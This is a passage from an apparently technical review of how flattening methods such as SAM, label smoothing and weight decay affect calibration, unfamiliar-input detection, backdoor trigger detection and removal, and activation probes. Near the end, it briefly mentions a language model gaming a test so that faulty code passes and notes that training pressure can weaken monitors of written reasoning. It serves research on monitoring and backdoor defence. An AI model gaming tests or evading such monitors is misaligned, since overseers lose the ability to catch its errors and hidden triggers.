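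The effect can be severe when a developer tolerates few errors. Xia and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers and measured how many of their answers could be accepted while keeping the error rate among accepted answers at 1%. With label smoothing, almost none could be. One of these classifiers was a vision transformer trained with SAM, so SAM did not prevent this. In a street scene, networks trained with and without smoothing both labeled part of the sidewalk as road, but only the one trained without smoothing marked that label as uncertain.

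Much of the information was still in the logits, so in this case the marker of wrong answers had moved to another quantity. Normalizing the logits after training largely restored the ability to reject wrong answers, because normalization lowers confidence more when the top logit is large.

Label smoothing also shows that calibration does not require much flattening. Tan and colleagues compared the ECE with the top Hessian eigenvalue in a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-100:

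| Training method | ECE | Top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.03% | 632 |
| Label smoothing | 2.31% | 584 |
| Focal loss | 1.85% | 497 |
| SAM | 1.27% | 178 |
| CSAM | 1.08% | 148 |

Sharpness and miscalibration were positively correlated, but label smoothing removed over 80% of the calibration error and only about 8% of the curvature, a drop smaller than the reported uncertainty. Low calibration error is therefore poor evidence that a network is flat. Neither low calibration error nor flatness guarantees that a network's confidence will reveal its errors.

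Temperature scaling also improves calibration, but it hardly changes error detection. Dividing the logits by a constant can reorder the confidences only when there are more than two classes, because confidence then also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other classes. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, a temperature chosen on held-out images lowered the 110-layer network's error-detection AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.850 to 0.847.

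### Weight decay

Weight decay limits the size of a network's logits, so it should improve calibration if the network is overconfident and worsen it if the network is underconfident. Graph neural networks, which process data about linked items, are often underconfident. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) finds that decay affects their confidence mainly through the final layer. Reducing decay in that layer improves calibration more than changing it throughout the network, and changing it throughout often lowers accuracy substantially.

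This explains how decay can change calibration with little effect on the network's overall curvature. Scaling up the final layer's weights multiplies every logit by the same factor, much as temperature scaling does. We should therefore expect decay to change calibration more than error detection, unless it also changes the features the final layer uses.

### Calibration in language models

Instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests, tends to make models overconfident. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found this in every language it tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data.

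Label smoothing can remove much of this calibration error. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned open models with and without smoothing and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With one tuning dataset, smoothing of 0.1 reduced the ECE from 9.6% to 2.8% for Mistral-7B, from 5.0% to 1.2% for LLaMA3-8B, and from 34.1% to 2.0% for Gemma2-2B. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point.

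Smoothing helped less in LLaMA3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights. Huang and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on entropy. A small model with a large vocabulary has to spread some probability over many tokens, so it cannot become very overconfident. Gemma2-2B still benefited, which they attribute partly to a cap on its logits.

Their main results cover accuracy and calibration error but not error detection. A developer who chose label smoothing for its low calibration error could therefore get a model whose mistakes are harder to detect, as happened with image classifiers.

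SAM improves calibration in image classifiers but might not do so in language models. Singh and colleagues found that it flattens language models mainly by making their predictions more extreme, which would tend to increase overconfidence. Tan and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so their results may not apply to language models.

### The Laplace approximation

A model's confidence is computed from a single set of trained weights, but other weights may fit the data almost as well and give different answers. The Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the loss around the trained weights to estimate how much the answers would vary.

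Suppose a model has one weight, and its total training loss near the minimum w\* is ½h(w − w\*)². Here h is the curvature of the loss summed over all training examples, not averaged. When the loss is a negative log-probability, the plausibility of a weight is proportional to e^(−loss), which gives a bell curve around w\* with variance 1/h. A prior belief that weights are small adds a constant λ to the curvature, so the variance becomes

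1/(h + λ).

If J is the rate at which the logit changes with the weight, the variance of the logit is J²/(h + λ). With many weights, h becomes a matrix and J a vector of rates. The model averages its predicted probabilities over this range of logits.

The table uses λ = 1, J = 2 and a logit of 3, which gives a confidence of 0.95 before averaging.

| Curvature h | Standard deviation of the weight | Standard deviation of the logit | Confidence after averaging |
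|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 |

In a Laplace approximation, lower curvature means that the data constrain a weight less, so the uncertainty about that weight is wider and the averaged confidence is lower. Whether flattening a model increases this uncertainty depends on how the flattening works.

For a two-class model with n similar training examples, if the logit is linear in the weight, the curvature is h = np(1 − p)J². Flattening can reduce either J or, through saturation, p(1 − p). With n = 100 and λ = 1:

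| Network | Curvature h | Variance of the weight | Variance of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, J = 2 | 36 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Flattened by halving J | 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Flattened by saturation, p = 0.99 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

Halving J makes the weight more uncertain but reduces its effect on the output, and the two changes nearly cancel. When the network saturates, the logit becomes much more uncertain, but averaging lowers the confidence only from 0.99 to about 0.985 because the logit is so far from zero. So the Laplace approximation would do little to expose a confident error of this kind.

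The size of the dataset also limits how much flattening can increase uncertainty in the weights. In Foret and colleagues' experiment, SAM reduced the top eigenvalue of the average loss from 24 to 1. With 50,000 training examples and λ = 1, the standard deviation of the weights in the sharpest direction would rise from 0.0009 to 0.0045. In a direction with no curvature, it would be 1 with or without SAM. Most of the uncertainty in the weights therefore comes from directions that were already flat.

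In those directions, the bell curve may be much too wide, because the Laplace approximation, like influence functions, assumes that the curvature at the minimum stays the same far from it.

### Averaging over networks at flat and sharp minima

*Flat Posterior Does Matter For Bayesian Model Averaging* (Lim, Yeom and colleagues, 2024) examined whether flatness helps when a model averages the predictions of several networks sampled from a distribution over weights. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, sampled networks with a lower top eigenvalue tended to have lower ECE and fewer errors. Averaging more networks from a sharper distribution did not match the performance of a flatter one.

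Their own method looks for the distribution near the current one that gives the highest loss, then trains against it, much as SAM does with a single set of weights. Combined with a standard sampling method on CIFAR-100, it cut the ECE of a residual network from 9.0% to 2.9%. But with another way of approximating the distribution, the ECE of a vision transformer on the same data was 3.7% without the method and 3.8% with it. *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also reports better calibration from flatter distributions. These results concern calibration and accuracy, so they do not show that averaging over flatter networks makes individual errors easier to detect.

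### Laplace uncertainty in language models

In language models, researchers apply the Laplace approximation only to the small matrices that LoRA adds during fine-tuning, and even then they need K-FAC to approximate the curvature. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method also has to compute gradients through the model for each new question. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) reports that the Laplace approximation improves accuracy only slightly and involves a trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

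In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared it with simpler methods on models of up to 14 billion weights. Their results show that fine-tuning can make a model more accurate but its confidence less reliable. On Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning with two choices per question, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76% but also raised the average cross-entropy loss from 1.66 to 2.61. Assigning 50% to each choice would give a loss of only 0.69, so the fine-tuned model must have been very confident in many of its wrong answers.

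They also added heavy noise to medical images and measured the entropy of a vision-language model's predictions on the questions it got wrong. Entropy stayed low after ordinary fine-tuning, with or without a weight decay of 0.01. It was much higher with the Laplace approximation, and a monitor needs high entropy on wrong answers to detect them. However, the comparison leaves out entropy on the questions the model got right. If that rose just as much, errors would be no easier to detect.

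The Laplace approximation performed inconsistently across datasets and used far more memory than the other methods. It did worse than the other Bayesian methods when the model chose which examples to label next, starting from only ten. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that so little data produced a poor estimate of curvature. Temperature scaling, which requires no estimate of curvature, was competitive with the Bayesian methods on the noisy-image test and a standard calibration test. The researchers recommend that developers who mainly want calibrated confidence collect a validation set and use temperature scaling.

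## Curvature as a sign of unfamiliar inputs and planted triggers

A classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles will still pick one of its classes when given a picture of a house number. Monitors for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs try to flag inputs like this, of a kind the model was not trained on. Unlike the Laplace approximation, some of these monitors use the curvature of the loss on the new input itself. This curvature tends to be higher when the input is unfamiliar.

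### Curvature on familiar and unfamiliar images

Park and colleagues measured the top Hessian eigenvalue, a measure of curvature in the weights, on familiar images, moderately different ones (near OOD) and very different ones (far OOD). For the CIFAR classifiers, the near group contained photographs of other objects, and the far group contained handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

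| Training data | Familiar | Near OOD | Far OOD | Near ÷ familiar | Far ÷ familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 203 | 1,228 | 3,417 | 6.1 | 16.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 317 | 682 | 2,348 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | 549 | 942 | 1,148 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | 702 | 1,171 | 1,972 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The ratios depend heavily on which unfamiliar images are averaged. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, images of house numbers had 15 times the curvature of familiar images, while textures and scenes had about three times. The far average for ImageNet-200 seems to leave out one of its three datasets, and including that dataset would raise the ratio from 2.1 to 3.0.

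Confidence probably explains much of the pattern. A network's confidence is usually high on familiar images, so saturation flattens the loss there. Park and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with two classes. In that model, unfamiliar inputs have higher curvature than familiar ones if they lie closer to the class boundary on average, and lower curvature if they lie further away. Judged by curvature, a confident mistake on an unfamiliar image would therefore look like a familiar input.

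### FOLD, a detector based on curvature in the features

Computing a Hessian in the weights for every new image is slow. Park and colleagues' detector, FOLD, instead computes curvature in the features, which are the numbers that the last layer receives. It works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and record its features, h.
2. Divide h by its own length raised to a power α between 0 and 1.
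3. Apply the last layer to get the logits z and the predicted probabilities p.
4. Replace the cross-entropy loss with log Σ exp(zᵢ), which needs no label but has the same matrix of second derivatives in the logits, diag(p) − ppᵀ.
5. Convert this to curvature in the features, Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where row wᵢ of W holds the last layer's weights for class i. The trace of this matrix is the score, and a high score suggests an unfamiliar image.

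The trace equals

Σ pᵢ‖wᵢ − w̄‖², where w̄ = Σ pᵢwᵢ.

The score therefore measures how far apart the weight vectors of the plausible classes are. For two classes whose weight vectors are 2 apart, the score is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to one of them. This is 0.04 when p is 0.99 and 0.96 when p is 0.6.

FOLD had an average AUROC of 0.872 across the four benchmarks, compared with 0.863 for the best earlier method, ReAct, which caps unusually large activations. Combining the two gave 0.879. Running FOLD takes about as long as an ordinary prediction.

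The lead over ReAct depends on using some unfamiliar images to choose α. A variant called AUTOFOLD chooses α using only familiar images, and imitates unfamiliar ones by deleting the logit of the correct class. Its average AUROC was 0.862, marginally below ReAct's.

Curvature also adds little to confidence once both use normalized features. With the best normalization for each, confidence (the network's highest predicted probability) had an AUROC of 0.920 on CIFAR-10 and 0.883 on ImageNet-200, while the curvature score, FOLD, had 0.925 and 0.887. Without FOLD, a developer could use normalized confidence and lose at most about 0.005 AUROC on either benchmark.

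### Why partial normalization works better than full normalization

Long feature vectors produce large logits, which saturate the predictions. Dividing by the length prevents this, but the length can help distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Suppose a two-class network's logit is the feature vector's length times its alignment with the direction that separates the classes. The table shows the curvature with respect to the logit, p(1 − p), for three images.

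| Image | Length | Alignment | No normalization (α = 0) | Partial (α = 0.5) | Full (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.039 | 0.197 |
| Unfamiliar, short features | 5 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.087 | 0.197 |
| Unfamiliar, long features | 20 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.087 | 0.235 |

Without normalization, the familiar image has the same score as the unfamiliar image with long features, and with full normalization it has the same score as the unfamiliar image with short features. Only partial normalization separates it from both.

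On CIFAR-10, full normalization raised FOLD's AUROC from 0.897 to 0.925. On ImageNet-200, the AUROC was 0.878 without normalization, 0.887 with partial normalization and 0.622 with full normalization. Park and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of information about feature length, which matters more when the images within a class vary widely. This cannot fully explain the drop, because the highest predicted probability still had an AUROC of 0.877 when computed from the same fully normalized features. One likely reason is that short features spread the probability almost evenly over 200 classes, so the trace depends mainly on the fixed weight vectors and hardly at all on which class is most probable.

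Baek and colleagues found that SAM acts partly like a penalty on the last layer's weights and activations, so it may shorten the features. If it does, a value of α chosen for an ordinary network could be wrong for one trained with SAM. A developer should choose α again before concluding that the signal is gone.

### Detecting unfamiliar images after training with SAM

Park and colleagues used standard pretrained classifiers and do not describe any of them as trained with SAM, so their results show that the marker exists in ordinary networks but not whether it survives flattening. FOLD depends on an image only through the predicted probabilities, so SAM can affect the score only by changing those probabilities or the last layer. If SAM makes the network less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, the score should improve. If SAM makes all predictions more extreme, as it tends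 to in language models, the score could get worse.

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) provides a direct comparison for detectors that use distance instead of curvature. Li, Chang and Chen trained networks on CIFAR-10 and scored each new image by its distance from a nearby training image in the network's feature space. They wanted a detector that also works on adversarial images, which contain small changes meant to mislead the network. Adversarial training, which includes such images in the training data, tends to make the loss sharper, so they added a version of SAM designed for curved feature spaces.

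The table gives the AUROC for two network designs, one that places the features on a sphere and one that combines a sphere with a hyperbolic space. The averages cover unaltered images and five kinds of adversarial change.

| Training | Combined, unaltered | Combined, average | Sphere, unaltered | Sphere, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.961 | 0.795 | 0.884 | 0.784 |
| SAM | 0.960 | 0.804 | 0.868 | 0.790 |
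| Adversarial | 0.949 | 0.945 | 0.941 | 0.870 |
| Adversarial with SAM | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.922 | 0.914 |

On unaltered images, SAM lowered the AUROC in three of the four comparisons, but never by more than 0.02. It raised the average in all four, most clearly for the sphere design with adversarial training. SAM therefore did not erase the distance marker. Li and colleagues did not test a curvature score on the same networks, so their results don't show whether the two markers respond differently to SAM.

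### Language-model detectors use distances

Some recent detectors for language models adapt methods from OOD detection without using curvature. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat the next token as a choice among classes and estimate how far the features would have to move for another token to have a higher logit. The estimate is the gap between the two tokens' logits divided by the distance between their weight vectors. They divide this by the length of the feature vector, then average over likely alternative tokens and over the steps of the answer.

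The distance score detected a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's wrong answers to commonsense questions with an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.632 for the perplexity of the model's answer. Another score, based on how closely the features align with the chosen token's weight vector, reached 0.661.

With only two classes and fixed weights, distance to the boundary and curvature with respect to the logit give the same ranking of examples, because both depend only on the size of the logit. But when the logit rises from 10 to 20, the distance doubles, while the curvature shrinks by a factor of about 22,000. In a very confident model, a distance score is therefore easier to compute accurately and to set a threshold on.

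However, distance scores can fail in other ways. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) summarized how a language model's representations of a text changed from layer to layer, and measured each text's distance from a set of ordinary texts. For hate speech, the AUROC was 0.444, so hateful texts tended to be closer to that set than ordinary texts were. A classifier trained on labeled examples reached 0.644 with the same features.

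The distance score failed because the hateful texts formed a tighter cluster. Suppose ordinary texts lie at −3 and 3 on a line and hateful ones at 0.5 and 1.5. The center of the hateful group is further from zero than the center of the ordinary group, but each hateful text is closer to zero than any ordinary one. If a monitor fails after flattening, a developer should therefore check whether the features still separate the cases before concluding that the signal is gone.

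Differences in text length can also make a detector look better than it is. Another score in Saghir's tests detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but the AUROC fell to 0.530 when the spam and ordinary messages had similar lengths.

### Are networks with planted triggers sharper?

An attacker who can alter some of the training data can plant a trigger, a pattern that makes the network give an answer the attacker chose. Without the pattern, the network behaves normally. Unlike a memorized wrong label, a trigger affects many training examples in the same way. By the averaging argument for memorization, the trigger should occupy a direction in the weights that those examples share, where its curvature would not average away. But a network that has learned the trigger well is very confident on inputs that contain it, and this saturation could hide the curvature.

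Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, report that networks with triggers reach sharper minima than clean networks, even when the loss is measured on clean images. They then fine-tuned the networks on a set of clean images about 1% the size of the training set. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for BadNets, a standard trigger. Trigger success is the share of images with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's class.

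| Fine-tuning | Top eigenvalue | Trigger success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 574 | 100% | 93.0% |
| Last layer, SGD | 556 | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Whole network, SGD | 4.4 | 4.9% | 85.9% |
| Last layer, curvature-aware method | 2.8 | 1.9% | 88.3% |

The curvature-aware method rescales each step using the Fisher information. With three other triggers, too, curvature and the trigger either both remained or both nearly disappeared. None of the fine-tuned networks had low curvature and a working trigger, the combination that would indicate harmful erasure. However, fine-tuning also changed accuracy and probably confidence, so the hundredfold drop in curvature may not have come from the loss of the trigger.

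Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues later tracked four kinds of trigger throughout training in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) and found that the gap in sharpness became clear towards the end. Their theorem shows only that the upper limit on curvature is higher for a network with a trigger, which does not imply that the curvature itself is higher.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, found a less regular pattern when it measured the loss's curvature in the weights separately on clean images and on images with the trigger. Networks with a planted trigger usually had a flat loss on clean images. On images with the trigger, the loss was even flatter for some kinds of trigger and very sharp for others. A curvature monitor could therefore miss some triggers even in networks that nobody has deliberately flattened.

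The raw values also differ too much between studies to support a general threshold. *BackdoorBench* calls a top eigenvalue of 176 on clean images "very sharp", but Park and colleagues measured 203 on familiar images in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. To check a network for triggers using curvature, one would need to compare it with a clean network that has the same architecture and training recipe.

### Fine-tuning with SAM on clean data

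Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested whether SAM can remove triggers. They took CIFAR-10 networks with ten kinds of trigger and fine-tuned them on clean images amounting to 5% of the training data:

| Fine-tuning | Average trigger success | Average accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 91.2% |
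| Ordinary | 38.8% | 91.8% |
| SAM | 2.5% | 92.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove a planted trigger because the network already fits the clean images, so the gradients are small and the weights hardly change. The neurons that respond most to the trigger tend to have large weights. Zhu and colleagues used a version of SAM that allows larger displacements for larger weights, so it disturbs these neurons more than others. Afterward, the weights were spread more evenly across neurons. The uneven spread had been one marker of the trigger, but losing it was harmless because the trigger was gone too.

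This evidence supports using SAM to remove triggers, but it does not establish that flatness removes them, because large weights could also explain the result. Karim and colleagues' 2024 method tests flatness more directly, since it penalizes the trace of the Fisher information, a stand-in for the Hessian trace. It also penalizes changes to weights that matter for clean images. Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, it lowered trigger success by an average of 95.9 percentage points, compared with 94.3 for SAM. It lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 4.5 for SAM.

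A defense can also remove a trigger's effect without making the network's loss flatter. In *BackdoorBench*, some defenses made the loss sharper on both clean images and images with the trigger. *BackdoorBench* also notes that curvature on images with the trigger means little after a successful defense, because the network is no longer at a minimum of the loss on those images. When the defender knows the trigger, checking whether it still works is therefore a better test of removal than measuring curvature.

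### Training with SAM on poisoned data

SAM has the opposite effect when the training data still contain the trigger. In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on poisoned data with and without SAM, then looked for the poisoned images using existing detectors, which search for unusual patterns in a network's activations. The table compares the two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned. Blended is another standard trigger.

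| Trigger | Detector | Caught, ordinary | Caught, SAM | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Spectral Signature | 70.8% | 86.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| BadNets | Beatrix | 56.6% | 98.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Blended | Spectral Signature | 32.9% | 90.6% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Blended | Beatrix | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

SAM improved detection in all four cases. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared each neuron's activation on the same images with and without the trigger. SAM increased the difference in the neurons that responded most to the trigger and often reduced it in the others. As a result, the poisoned images were further from the clean ones in the network's feature space.

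SAM also spread out the features of clean images, which can cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the features to correct for this, and the combination usually improved detection further, but one detector, Activation Clustering, got worse. It had caught 96.8% of the BadNets images with false alarms on 0.1% of the clean ones. With SAM and rescaling, it caught 95.4% with false alarms on 13.3%. In a dataset of 50,000 images, that is an increase from about 50 false alarms to about 6,300.

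Zhang and colleagues did not measure curvature, so it is still unknown how SAM affects a monitor that uses curvature to detect triggers. If SAM flattened these networks, as it usually does, they would have flatter minima and also respond more strongly to the trigger. A monitor that flags unusually sharp networks could then miss the trigger, while the activation detectors found it more easily. A developer who trains with SAM on data from untrusted sources should therefore not treat low curvature as evidence that the network has no triggers.

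## Monitors that read activations or written reasoning

Many monitors of language models read either the model's activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next, or the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. These monitors do not use curvature, so flattening can affect them only by changing the model's features or its text.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one that detects wrong answers, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers and records the activations a at one layer. The developer then fits a vector u and a number b so that the score

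u·a + b

is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Suppose the average activations for wrong and right answers are 2 apart, and the activations within each group have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best linear probe then has an AUROC of 0.92. The table shows how well the old probe and one that the developer retrains afterward perform if further training changes the activations.

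| Change to the activations | AUROC, old probe | AUROC, retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| All activations halved | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Direction from right to wrong turns by 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Direction from right to wrong turns by 90° | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Averages move to 1 apart | 0.76 | 0.76 |

When the direction that separates the groups of activations rotates, the old probe becomes less accurate, but the information is still in the activations. A retrained probe gets worse only if the gap between the groups shrinks relative to the spread within them.

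The effect of flattening on a probe depends on how the method changes the features, which curvature does not determine. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling can make the top Hessian eigenvalue arbitrarily large, but it multiplies all of a layer's activations by the same factor. A linear probe therefore ranks cases in the same order as before, although its threshold may need adjusting.

### SAM and the rank of the features

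SAM tends to confine a network's features to fewer directions. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) measures this with the feature rank, the smallest number of directions that cover 99% of the variance in a layer's features. In 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, SAM lowered the rank throughout training. A larger radius ρ always lowered it further, even when ρ was so large that test error rose.

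They also used 12,800 images to measure public ImageNet models, including ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and Mixer-B/16, which processes image patches without attention.

| Network | Where measured | Rank, ordinary | Rank, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Halfway through | 412 | 346 |
| ViT-B/16 | Last block | 680 | 617 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Halfway through | 425 | 369 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Three-quarters through | 301 | 477 |
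| Mixer-B/16 | Last block | 695 | 620 |

The rise in the Mixer was the only exception. The largest drop was from 595 to 314, in a bigger vision transformer. These models come from several research projects, so their training may have differed in ways other than the use of SAM, but the residual networks show the same trend under controlled conditions.

A lower rank could harm a probe if the lost directions contained the marker the probe reads, but the rank alone does not show whether they did. Suppose a layer's features vary in three directions, with variances of 90, 9.5 and 0.5. The first two cover 99.5% of the variance, so the feature rank is 2. If wrong answers are at 0.7 and right answers at −0.7 in the third direction, a probe can separate them perfectly, even though the rank does not include that direction.

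To show how SAM removes directions, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 ReLU neurons to imitate one with three. SAM reduced the feature rank, here the number of directions needed to explain 99.99% of the variance, from 19 to 4. At the largest radius, only 10 of the 100 neurons were active on any training example.

To a first approximation, SAM minimizes the loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient. For one example x with squared-error loss, that length is the size of the prediction error times ‖∇f‖, where f is the network's output and

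‖∇f‖² = (sum of squared activations) + ‖x‖² × (sum of squared output weights of the active neurons).

Switching a neuron off lowers both terms. Each SAM step therefore also pushes down slightly on the input to every active neuron, and neurons not needed to fit the data can end up permanently off. A probe could lose its marker this way if the marker depended on neurons that contributed nothing to the training task.

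The mechanism varies in larger networks. In one residual network, SAM left 77% of the units in the last block active, compared with 100% without it. In a vision transformer, SAM did not switch units off, and the lower rank came mainly from the attention layers. SAM also acts differently from weight decay. In the two-layer network, the weights grew with ρ, whereas weight decay would have shrunk them.

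The remaining features were still useful for other tasks. When Andriushchenko and colleagues used features from networks trained on one dataset to classify images from another by their ten nearest neighbors, SAM reduced the error. SAM also made matching photographs to captions more accurate, by 4.7 percentage points in one direction and 3.0 in the other, while lowering the rank. Forcing a low rank with a narrow final layer changed the error by less than a point either way, so the lower rank does not explain the improvement.

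### SAM and features that are hard to learn

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, tested probes directly. They used image datasets in which two features help predict the label, such as the type of bird and the background behind it. Models trained in the ordinary way tend to learn the easier feature and neglect the other.

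They trained networks with SGD and with SAM, then fitted a linear probe for each feature on the last layer's activations. They trained and tested the probes on images in which the two features were unrelated, so a probe could not succeed by detecting the wrong one. The table gives the probes' error rates, averaged over four runs. In the last two datasets, each example combines a handwritten digit with a photograph or an item of clothing.

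| Dataset | Harder feature | Easy, SGD | Easy, SAM | Hard, SGD | Hard, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | Gender | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Photograph | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Clothing | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM made the hard feature easier to read in all four datasets, although the gains on Waterbirds and FMNIST-MNIST were about the size of the variation between runs. This is compatible with a lower rank, because a linear probe needs only one direction for each feature.

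Springer and colleagues explain the gain with a simplified SAM that moves only the last layer's weights uphill. Suppose an image has an easy feature of size 1 and a hard one of size 0.1, and the last layer gives them weights of 2 and 0.5. The logit for the correct class is 2.05, and the slope of the loss with respect to it has size 0.114. An uphill step of length 1 lowers the weights to about 1.005 and 0.400. Two things then change:

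- The network is less certain, so the slope rises to 0.260 and the image counts for more in the update.
- The weight on the easy feature falls by half and the weight on the hard one by a fifth, so the hard feature gets a larger share of the update.

Together, these changes strengthen the training signal for the hard feature by 83% and for the easy one by 15%. In a toy problem, each change alone improved the hard feature, and both together matched the simplified SAM. Springer and colleagues confirmed on real images that SAM weights examples more evenly, but could not verify the second change there.

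These results suggest that SAM helps probes detect features that are redundant during training. A monitor may need to detect something that does not help the model predict its training labels, a case the experiment does not cover.

### Depth and the order of learning

SAM's preference for neglected features can be temporary, which makes it harder to state a simple rule about its effects. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) studies linear networks in which each input feature has its own chain of weights. With one layer, SAM ends up with the same classifier as gradient descent, but with two layers it can learn weak features first and strong ones later.

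Let μ be the size of a feature in the data and β its coefficient in the network's output, which is the product of the weights in its chain. With two layers and a single training example, β grows in proportion to itself at the rate

2μ(1 − ρμ/n),

where n increases with the weights. (This uses a rescaled measure of time, which does not affect which feature grows faster.) The table compares a weak feature with μ = 1 and a strong one with μ = 2, for ρ = 1.

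| n | Growth rate, weak feature | Growth rate, strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Any, without SAM | 2 | 4 |

While the weights are small, SAM suppresses the strong feature more than the weak one. As the weights grow, the strong feature overtakes the weak one. If the weights start too small, both features shrink to zero and the network learns nothing. If they start large enough, the strong feature leads throughout. At intermediate starting sizes, a weak feature's coefficient can temporarily be over ten times that of the strongest one. Moon and colleagues also found that a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits with SAM relied more on faint background pixels than one trained with gradient descent.

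A probe for a weak feature might therefore work best on a checkpoint from the middle of training. But β measures how much the output depends on a feature, and a probe can read a feature even when the output barely depends on it. In this linear network, each hidden activation is an input feature times a weight, so a probe can undo the scaling unless the weight is zero. The effect may also be brief in practice, because the strong feature in the example grows faster once n exceeds 3ρ, which is only 0.15 at SAM's common default of ρ = 0.05.

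The timing of SAM may matter more. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that SAM pushes on the activations in proportion to the square root of the loss, so the push is strongest early in training. In their two-layer experiment, they turned SAM off halfway through, and the low rank remained. Zhou and colleagues found that curvature depends instead on the end of training. SAM in the last few epochs flattened the network, and a long final stage of SGD left it sharper. Early SAM might therefore change what a probe reads without producing a flat minimum, while late SAM might flatten the network with little change to its features.

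### Probe accuracy with weight decay and Muon

Measurements from 2026 mostly show that training choices associated with flatness make features easier to read:

- **Weight decay:** Han and colleagues fitted linear probes for two tasks at each layer of pretrained language models. Models with stronger weight decay tended to have higher probe accuracy at every layer.
- **Muon on ImageNet:** *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear probe for ImageNet classes was roughly 2% more accurate after pretraining with Muon than with AdamW.
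- **Muon on other images:** *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) used linear probes to compare how well features transfer to four other image datasets. It also found that Muon's features spread over more directions than Adam's.

Muon may also lead to flatter minima. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found this for language models on every dataset it used, with one checkpoint per optimizer. If the same holds in pretraining, Muon reaches flatter minima with a higher feature rank and SAM reaches them with a lower one, so low rank would be a property of SAM rather than of flat minima in general.

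These probes read image classes or performed ordinary language tasks, so they provide only indirect evidence about monitors. Han and colleagues also found that probe accuracy rose with performance on later tasks, so the probes may have improved simply because the models did. The closest test of a monitor is still Zhang and colleagues' experiment with poisoned images, in which SAM made most activation-based detectors more effective.

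### Training pressure on written reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning, a monitor can search the text for signs of a shortcut, such as changing a test so that a faulty program passes. Training that acts on the written reasoning can weaken such a monitor. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

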